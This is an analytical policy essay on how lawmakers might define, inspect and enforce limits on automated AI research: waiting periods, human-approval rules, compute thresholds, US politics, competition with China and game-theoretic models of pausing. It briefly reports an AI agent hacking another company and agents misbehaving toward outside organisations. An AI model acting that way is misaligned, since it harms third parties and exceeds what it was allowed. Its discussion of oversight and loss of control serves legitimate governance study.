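People still do most of the planning. To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the test used only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, these scores show that the models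 are improving but not that they plan better than people. In the safety project where Claude far outperformed two researchers, people had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

Most of these figures come from one company's reports about itself. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues complained that outsiders depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" and that the evidence was too thin to measure or forecast automation. Companies have published much more since then, but they still choose what to publish. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech quoted by Scientific American, thinks they are jumping on a "hype train". People may also sincerely overestimate how much AI helps them. When METR (2026) asked people how much AI raised the value of their work, its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies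 in which people had overestimated AI's benefits.

### Four ways to draw the line

Lawmakers could define the forbidden activity by its outcome, by how much people take part, by which model does the work, or by how fast the results improve.

| Basis of the rule | Example | What an inspector would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No model may improve itself | Whether a model caused its own improvement |
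| Human involvement | No AI may build its successor without human approval | What people reviewed and understood |
| Model used | No model may assist research until nine months after its training | When training ended and which tasks count as research |
| Speed of progress | No company's models may improve faster than a set rate | How fast they are improving, and why |

### Banning an outcome

Khanna's bill would ban self-improving models, a phrase most voters would understand. But when Claude helps to train the next Claude, the old model doesn't change, so a company's lawyers could argue that the ban does not apply. If the ban also covered AI that designs other AI, it would prohibit some harmless work. In 2017, for example, Google was using one neural network to design others for tasks such as recognising images.

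In a harder case, the Chinese developer MiniMax marketed its M2.7 model as "self-evolving" in March 2026. Tom's Hardware reports MiniMax's claim that the model had improved its own scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, and handled a large share of the research on its own training. Nobody outside the company had replicated the results. Under a ban on self-improvement, a regulator would have to decide whether MiniMax had broken the law or just exaggerated in its advertising.

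*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that if a law prohibits whatever leads to human extinction, nobody can show a breach until it is too late to enforce the law. Prosecutors could still act after a model improved itself, but if it did so quickly, the proof may be a more dangerous model that already exists. The essay recommends strict liability, which would make a company answerable for entering a risky state whatever it had intended. This would avoid the problem with the gain-of-function rules, which depended on what scientists expected to happen.

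Supporters of a ban can reply that the law doesn't have to use the slogan's wording. In 1994 the US Congress passed what became known as an assault weapons ban, but the statute listed particular guns and features and limited new magazines to ten rounds. An AI law could similarly name precursors, the steps that lead to self-improvement, which is the approach the lawyer's essay favours.

However, a law that targets precursors can fail to achieve its purpose. After the 1994 federal assault weapons ban, gun makers removed features such as bayonet mounts and kept selling very similar rifles. The AI Incident Reporting Act could have a similar problem. In the wording that Fist and colleagues quote, it covers internal models that can speed up AI research only if they have shown that ability "when unprompted". Researchers normally prompt their models, so a literal reading would exclude most of the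 automation now under way.

### Requiring human involvement

A rule that people must approve the work addresses the fear that they will lose control of AI research. But a person can approve thousands of changes without reading them. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. An engineer could meet the rule by checking each fix for ten minutes, which would take about 130 hours in total, or for ten seconds, which would take just over two hours.

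Companies have a legitimate reason to rely less on human review, which Anthropic expects to become the bottleneck once Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Claude already checks every proposed change before it enters Anthropic's codebase, and Anthropic estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot. If AI finds mistakes that good engineers miss, a company may treat a compulsory human signature as a formality.

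A legislature could require people to understand experiments as well as approve them. Inspectors might pick an experiment at random and ask the person responsible why the company ran it, what it showed and what changed as a result. Bodkin and colleagues' proposal for comprehension audits rests on a similar idea. These interviews would expose a manager who approved everything without reading it, but inspectors would still have to decide how much understanding was enough, because no researcher understands every part of a frontier model, even one built entirely by people.

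A strict rule would also cover harmless work. A student who leaves an AI agent to improve a spam filter overnight is letting AI build AI without supervision, so the law would need to exempt small projects.

### Restricting the newest models

The nine-month rule from the AI Futures Project avoids questions about understanding by relying on a date, which is easier to check. But a model's training may not have a clear end. Companies first train a model to predict large amounts of text, then improve it in later rounds, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. These rounds can continue after release.

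The later rounds can matter a great deal. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's figures, lists three versions of Claude Sonnet that were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. If the nine months began when the first stage ended, a company could keep making the model more capable while it waited.

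If every new round of training instead restarted the waiting period, a company that retrained a model to remove a dangerous behavior could not use it in research for another nine months. Some companies would probably leave the fault in place. A regulator could exempt small updates, but it would need a way to measure how much each update had added to the model.

Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as research. A new model that writes billing software is not assisting AI research, but one that speeds up the company's data centres might be. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these judgments with practice. It also notes that a company could get around such controls by selling an outside firm access to its new model, then buying back the training data the firm produces with it. The group would ban such purchases.

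The larger weakness is that next year's nine-month-old model will be better than this year's. Once a model of that age could run the whole research process, a company could remove people from the work and still obey the rule.

### Limiting the speed of progress

A speed rule would directly address the fear that AI will advance faster than society can respond, but inspectors would struggle to measure a breach. For example, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's team spent 11 weeks examining the company's research and interviewed about 15 employees, and that the estimate covers only well-defined tasks. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If a law forbade companies to double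 their pace, this evidence could support a finding that Anthropic had broken it or that it had complied.

Anthropic's reports show how much can depend on a small difference in the estimated speedup from AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

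Measuring staff productivity instead would not resolve this, because experts disagree about how productivity affects overall progress. In a March poll, the median Anthropic researcher claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity boost it had observed. The guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is that making staff five times as fast would be enough to double it.

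Progress can also speed up for reasons other than automation. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies developed reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Claude was writing hardly any of Anthropic's code then, so a rule based on the speed of progress would probably have penalised companies for a good idea that people had.

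The opposite error, failing to detect full automation, is more serious. Fist and colleagues point out that full automation might only keep progress going at its present rate, for example because computing power is scarce. A company could then hand all its research over to AI without exceeding the limit. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

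### Why computing thresholds can miss automated research

Several AI laws and bills use a simpler test, the number of computing operations used to train a model. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, which weakens the case for relying on this test. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

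California's SB 53 covers developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Anthropic's largest models may still exceed that threshold, but the law would not cover a developer that got equally good results from smaller training runs.

A lower threshold would cover more models but would do little to help inspectors detect automation, because two training runs of the same size look alike whether people or AI designed them. Much of the research also happens in smaller jobs. AI agents could test thousands of ideas on small models and find a much better algorithm without any single job coming near the threshold. The automated research would be over before the company used that algorithm in a large training run.

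In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree on common loss limits and would not cross one until they could monitor and understand AI well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms but leaves out reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 on the capabilities index, against 149 for o3. Kaplan objects, among other things, that a limit on loss could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be riskier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing the figures but notes that differences in data and methods make it hard to compare companies.

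Computing power may be more useful as evidence of what a company is working on. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limiting the share that goes to research could slow the work even if no single job is large. In one version from the AI Futures Project, a company would spend at least 70% of its computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

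Someone would then have to separate safety research from other AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so that any capability research done there would be available to competitors. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define the work to be restricted. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid it, and they would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They admit that the simplest definition that meets their criteria would cover everything an AI company does.

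### What inspectors could observe

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute graded many ways to check compliance with a halt to dangerous AI work in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They used "high" for methods with no technical obstacle, "medium" for those that needed significant effort and "low" for those without a working prototype. Some of the low grades may be out of date, since AI has become much better at reading code and records.

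| Method | Readiness in 2025 | What it could show about automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring at data centres | High | How much computing power a company uses |
| Software that monitors computing jobs | Low | Which jobs are AI research |
| Auditors inside companies | Medium | Who approved the work and which model did it |
| AI systems that audit development | Low | Suspicious patterns in millions of records |
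| Whistleblowers | High | Deliberate violations |

Company logs would probably be the best evidence. AI agents work on computers, so a company can record every instruction, code change and approval. An inspector could see which model wrote a piece of code, how long a person looked at it and how often people rejected the AI's suggestions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. But companies keep their own logs and could move forbidden work to machines that they do not report. Even an honest company may not notice what its records contain. In July, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI took a week to notice that its AI agent was hacking another company.

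Employees could fill some of the gaps. An engineer would know whether colleagues were using a model before its waiting period had ended, and hundreds of people would have to keep a violation secret. California already protects employees who report an AI activity they reasonably believe is illegal or catastrophically dangerous. Staff are less reliable judges of speed. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, thought that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Automation also leaves fewer people in a position to report it, and very few would remain if AI ran the entire research process.

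Evaluators who work inside the companies can compare what staff say with the records. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR describes studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so rival companies will sometimes admit the same outsiders. Their access matters because the newest models may be secret, and an inspector who tested only public products would miss them. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's December charts included three unreleased models, one of them well ahead of the best model it had released.

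So far these visits depend on the companies' consent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, but readers cannot check the conclusion without the evidence. A law could let inspectors pass such evidence to a regulator in confidence. It would also have to stop companies from withdrawing access when they disliked the findings.

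### Can one rule be precise and still cover the danger?

None of the four definitions is both easy to check and broad enough to cover the main concerns about automated AI development. A rule based on a model's age is the easiest to check once a regulator has settled when training ends, but it lets older models fully automate the work. A rule requiring human involvement most directly addresses the worry about losing control. However, a signature would satisfy a version that is easy to check, and inspectors would have to use their judgment to enforce a meaningful one. A speed rule could cover an explosion in capabilities but miss a gradual loss of oversight. The outcome definition covers nearly everything in principle, but it gives companies the least guidance about what to avoid.

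Combining tests can help, depending on how lawmakers join them. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests that an international project should control only training that exceeds a computing threshold and aims at AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Requiring both conditions exempts most ordinary work, but a company could avoid control by either training a smaller model or describing its aim as building a general coding assistant.

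A stronger combination would apply only to the few companies with the most computing power. It would keep their newest models out of research, treat any work on model development as research unless the company could show otherwise, and require staff to explain the main experiments to inspectors with a legal right of entry. Lawmakers could write each part clearly enough to enforce, although the last would still involve some judgment. But the rule would be narrow mainly in the number of companies it covered. AI now writes most of these companies' code, so the rule would interrupt much of their daily work as well as the unsupervised self-improvement it targets.

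## What a narrow AI rule would cost and who would resist it

Even a clearly defined rule would fail if it burdened companies or governments more than they would accept. The burden of a narrow rule on automated AI development is hard to judge from its wording because it depends on how much research AI can do at the time. For example, a 90-day wait could be a minor inconvenience to a company one year and become the main limit on its progress the next.

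### Why the same wait gets more expensive

Suppose an AI company has just trained a new model and starts work on the next one. The work would take 120 days with help from the company's old model. The new model would speed it up, but the law makes the company wait before using it this way, so the company continues with the old model in the meantime.

Let L be the 120 days, W the wait, and s the new model's speed relative to the old one's. During the wait, the company completes W days' worth of the work. The new model does the remaining L − W days' worth in (L − W)/s days, so the whole cycle takes W + (L − W)/s days.

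| Speed of the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old model | 80 days | 85 days | 100 days | 110 days |
| 4 times the old model | 30 days | 40.5 days | 75 days | 97.5 days |

A 90-day wait makes the cycle a little over a third longer at the lower speed and more than triples it at the higher speed. Anthropic's 14-day wait would add 6% at the lower speed and 35% at the higher speed. Companies would therefore have far more reason to fight the same law once AI had improved than when Congress passed it.

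Companies are probably still in the cheaper row. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues infer from METR's work that Anthropic is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. That figure compares today's AI with no AI, so the speedup from one model to the next is presumably smaller. But they also forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Most of the draft SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed, so companies could be in the expensive row before they had to comply. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and she thinks it already has.

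The example assumes that AI speeds up every stage of the work equally, but a training run on a fixed number of chips takes about as long whether people or AI designed it. The example also covers only one cycle. In the next cycle, the "old" model is the one that has just finished its wait, so the work takes less than 120 days. If the work took less time than the wait, the company would finish each successor before it could use the current model, and its research would always run at least one model behind.

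Simulations of several generations of models suggest that the total delay would be modest. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimates that a 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

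Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not provide that extra time. The companies may tolerate the speed limit partly because it would achieve much less than Amodei hoped.

### What companies would give up

A rule that caused a full year's delay would require much more of AI companies. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of a company's computing power. They estimate that a limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The company in their example spends 64% of its computing power on such research, so it would have to cut that by about three-quarters. It could recover some of the money by using the freed chips to serve paying customers, but it would still lose the research.

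Companies might also lose less time than the calculations imply. Parrack points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. The company has also notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its AI agents. Parrack argues that if slower development prevented such setbacks, it might not slow the United States down at all. This is possible but speculative, since a waiting period prevents accidents only if the company uses the time to look for faults.

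annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would write that condition into the rule. A company would file a digital fingerprint of each new model with an auditor, then use the model only for safety tests until the wait ended. The wait could start at 10 days and rise to 90, which would give companies time to adapt. But if AI's speed advantage rose from 1.5 to 4 over the same period, the delay in each cycle would grow from about 3 days to 68. Legislators who chose a gentle start would be leaving the real dispute to their successors.

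Patients and others who would benefit from AI would also lose out. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a four-month delay would make some cures arrive too late for some people. He still favours slowing down because he thinks the danger of losing control of AI outweighs this harm.

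### How automated AI development differs from the precedents

Earlier restrictions mostly covered activities that were less valuable to the people who had to stop, or that had an acceptable substitute.

| | Editing embryos for pregnancy | Gain-of-function research | Blinding lasers | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Automated AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value when restricted | Almost none | Low | A few weapons contracts | None | Very high |
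| Number of actors | Many clinics could try it | 21 projects in the 2014 pause | A few armies and suppliers | Four governments by 1963 | A handful of leading companies |
| Private funding | Common | Uncommon | Little | None | Dominant |
| Substitutes | Testing embryos for disease | Studying natural strains | Other weapons | Tests underground | Older models and human researchers |
| Visibility of breaches | High once a child is born | Low without an accident | High after use in battle | High from a distance | Low from outside |
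| Military interest | Very low | Some, for defence against disease | Limited | Very high | High |

The main political advantage of an AI rule is that only a few companies lead the field. Inspectors could visit all of them, whereas no government could watch every fertility clinic. A disadvantage is that the research is privately funded, so a president can't stop it by withholding grants.

Nuclear testing is the most encouraging comparison, since governments badly wanted to test and still accepted the 1963 limit. But underground tests were a good substitute that let them keep developing weapons. Under a waiting period, companies would also have a substitute, their previous model, but it gets worse as they come to depend more on what the rule forbids. In the example above, the previous model works at two-thirds of the new one's speed when s is 1.5, but at only a quarter when s is 4.

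Breaches were also much easier to detect in 1963, because nuclear tests in the atmosphere left fallout that other countries could measure. If a company secretly used a new AI model a month early, a foreign government would probably have no way to find out. An American company might therefore accept that a US regulator could enforce the wait on its domestic rivals by inspecting their records, but still object that nobody could check its competitors in China.

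### Companies that want limits, and what kind

The leading developers disagree about who should limit AI. Parekh notes that hours after Amodei published his November proposals, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called in an essay for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. But the essay includes no waiting period, government role or means of enforcement, so a company can support its plan and still oppose Amodei's bill.

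Chipmakers have different interests. Parekh explains that a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips, unlike limits on what models can do. Amodei considered both in September and now prefers limits on what models can do. His waiting period would also let companies keep buying chips, so Nvidia has less to lose from it than from a cap. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has nevertheless played down the dangers of AI, and he may fear that a mild limit would lead to stricter ones.

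In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg suggested moving some of Meta's computing power from research to serving customers. Leicht adds that a cynic would note that Meta has been better at distributing mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. A company that is behind in research has less to lose from a limit on it.

Supporters of stricter limits have so far not tried to block the narrow rule. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China, but he calls the 60-to-90-day wait a good first step and asks for a longer one. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly favours a cap on computing power but recommends promoting whichever policy is clearly more feasible. In the cloning debate, by contrast, supporters of a total ban helped defeat the partial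 one.

### The White House

President Trump is the most important opponent of a mandatory slowdown. At the United Nations in September 2026, he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep America ahead of China. Roll Call reports that he also repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A week earlier, he had dismissed warnings about runaway AI in social media posts. That same day, according to ifeng's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, he phoned Huang, who was on stage at an event, and called the push for a slowdown politically motivated.

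His adviser David Sacks is somewhat more flexible. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that "this is becoming a panic". He thinks companies should make their own products safe and slow down by themselves if they have to. He objected when Amodei asked for an antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss a joint slowdown, and compared the request to bargaining. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rely on product liability, which lets people sue over harm, instead of official approval. Liability gives companies a reason to take care, but a lawsuit can begin only after somebody has been harmed, so it is a poor defence against an irreversible accident.

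Sacks told Bloomberg that he would accept transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent. That suggests Trump might sign a disclosure law but veto a compulsory wait. Sacks objected to Amodei's November plan partly because of its reach. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he complained that the proposed cut-off was about 100 times below the computing used for leading models and would burden smaller developers. A waiting period for only the top few companies would avoid this problem, but it would not satisfy someone who opposes any compulsory delay.

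The administration's actions have been less consistent than its speeches. It used export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models, and the NSA asked companies to pause research on breaking encryption. Leicht thinks politicians no longer accept competition with China as reason enough to do nothing. If they become frightened before anyone has prepared a careful method, he expects them to shut down a laboratory or two, or simply tell chief executives that self-improvement is banned. Trump's September statements count against this prediction, but the summer's export controls were much like what he describes. A narrow rule probably has a better chance with this White House as an emergency security measure than as part of a plan to slow AI down.

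### Congress after the elections

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation and that some senators want a special committee on AI. This helps any restriction get a hearing, but a bill still needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto, and both routes require Republican support.

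A comprehensive bill may also be a poor place for a narrow rule, because Democrats could include a waiting period and then trade it away to save provisions on jobs or children's safety that more voters care about. The annual defence act is more promising. It can include new laws, and presidents seldom veto it, although Trump did in December 2020 and Congress overrode him within days. A short clause on automated AI research might survive in such a bill, as the ban on germline editing has survived in spending laws, if its sponsors could present it as protecting national security.

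States can act without federal permission, and the elections encouraged them to. Candidates for governor who promised tougher rules for data centres won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to Parekh. But the local votes on data centres suggested that voters angry about electricity bills do not necessarily want limits on AI research.

### China

Contacts between the United States and China in the autumn produced a communication channel but no limit on AI. President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in the last full week of September. Senator Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits, including a ban on superintelligence, and Representative Khanna called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". The White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, and Amodei welcomed these steps.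 A hotline might help in an emergency, and both governments could accept it because it would not slow either down.

How much the United States can slow down without losing its lead over China depends on the size of that lead. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and warned that too much regulation could lose it. On that estimate, the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait would use up between half and two-thirds of the lead, and Larsen and Dean's cap would use up all of it. If China is only 90 days behind, as some estimates suggested during the pause on cryptography research, even the 60-day wait would be too long for anyone determined to keep the lead.

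Parrack thinks this way of counting misses America's main advantage: it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety and still keep up. This argument depends on effective export controls, and Parrack recognises that China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. Parrack also argues that slower development would give American laboratories time to improve their security. Without better security, China could quickly erase much of the lead by stealing models or research secrets.

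China's own willingness to accept limits is harder to judge. Its government proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, but that autumn Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Lifland doubts that a slowdown in the United States alone could be enough, because he thinks people will need many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, far longer than any American lead would last.

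### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to show that the usual objection to a pause holds only under certain conditions. The objection is that each country would do better to keep racing whatever its rival did. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

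In their model, two countries each choose whether to race or pause. Racing is faster, but if a country that races wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, with ruinous results for both. A country that pauses moves more safely and can still reach superintelligence first. The choice depends mainly on how bad each country thinks a loss of control would be compared with the benefit of a safe win. The size of the lead, the winner's advantage over the loser and the uncertainty of the technology also matter.

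Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes. If catastrophe seems bad enough, each country pauses regardless of what the other does. If it seems mild enough, both race. Between these extremes, each may want to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, which is the stag hunt that Carlsmith described. In the fourth outcome, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while its rival races to overtake it.

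Suppose two equally capable countries are in a winner-take-all contest, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on the paper's scale). Under the paper's formulas, a country should keep to a mutual pause if it thinks catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. It should pause against a racing rival only if it thinks that ratio is at least 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed is then less likely to decide the contest.

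A clear lead makes restraint more attractive to the leader than to its rival. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries paused, and uncertainty stays at its original level. The leader should then pause even against a racing rival once catastrophe is 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The follower should keep racing against a pausing leader until catastrophe is 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. In this model, America's lead is a reason to slow down, though Trump cites it as a reason to race. But the lead also gives China less reason to pause, and a president who dismisses the danger would underestimate the harm of catastrophe too much for any of this to matter.

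Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly take the danger seriously, but much of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024. It includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. They also assume a 15% risk, based on surveys of researchers. Researchers' median estimates for human extinction are often about 5%, though estimates for a broader range of disasters are higher.

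### Does the argument extend to a narrow rule?

The model includes only a full pause and an unrestricted race. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a middle option, with more safety but continued development, and expect it to be rational only in very specific circumstances. As a rough test using their equations, suppose a narrow rule cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 12% and gives up a fifth as much speed as a full pause. For two equal rivals, adopting the rule unilaterally makes sense once catastrophe is about 4 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 8.9 times for a full pause. A government that is worried about catastrophe but does not trust its rival might therefore reasonably choose the narrow rule.

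The narrow rule is harder to sustain as an agreement between the two countries. Each should keep to it only if catastrophe is at least 2.8 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 for a mutual pause, because a small violation raises a country's chance of winning more, relative to the added danger, than a large one does. However, the pause looks stable partly because the model does not allow small violations of it. If a country could cheat on the pause by accepting a 3% risk, the pause's threshold would rise to about 3.3. The case for one country adopting a narrow rule on its own is therefore firmer than any conclusion about which agreement would last.

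All of this assumes that a narrow rule reduces risk in proportion to how much it slows AI development, and nobody has shown that a waiting period does. The reduction could be larger than that if most of the danger comes from unsupervised self-improvement and the rule targets it, or smaller if companies use the wait only to prepare the next training run.

Competition between American companies is easier to manage than competition with China. Congress could use inspections and fines to make sure that all the companies waited, but the same law would give it no assurance that China was waiting too.
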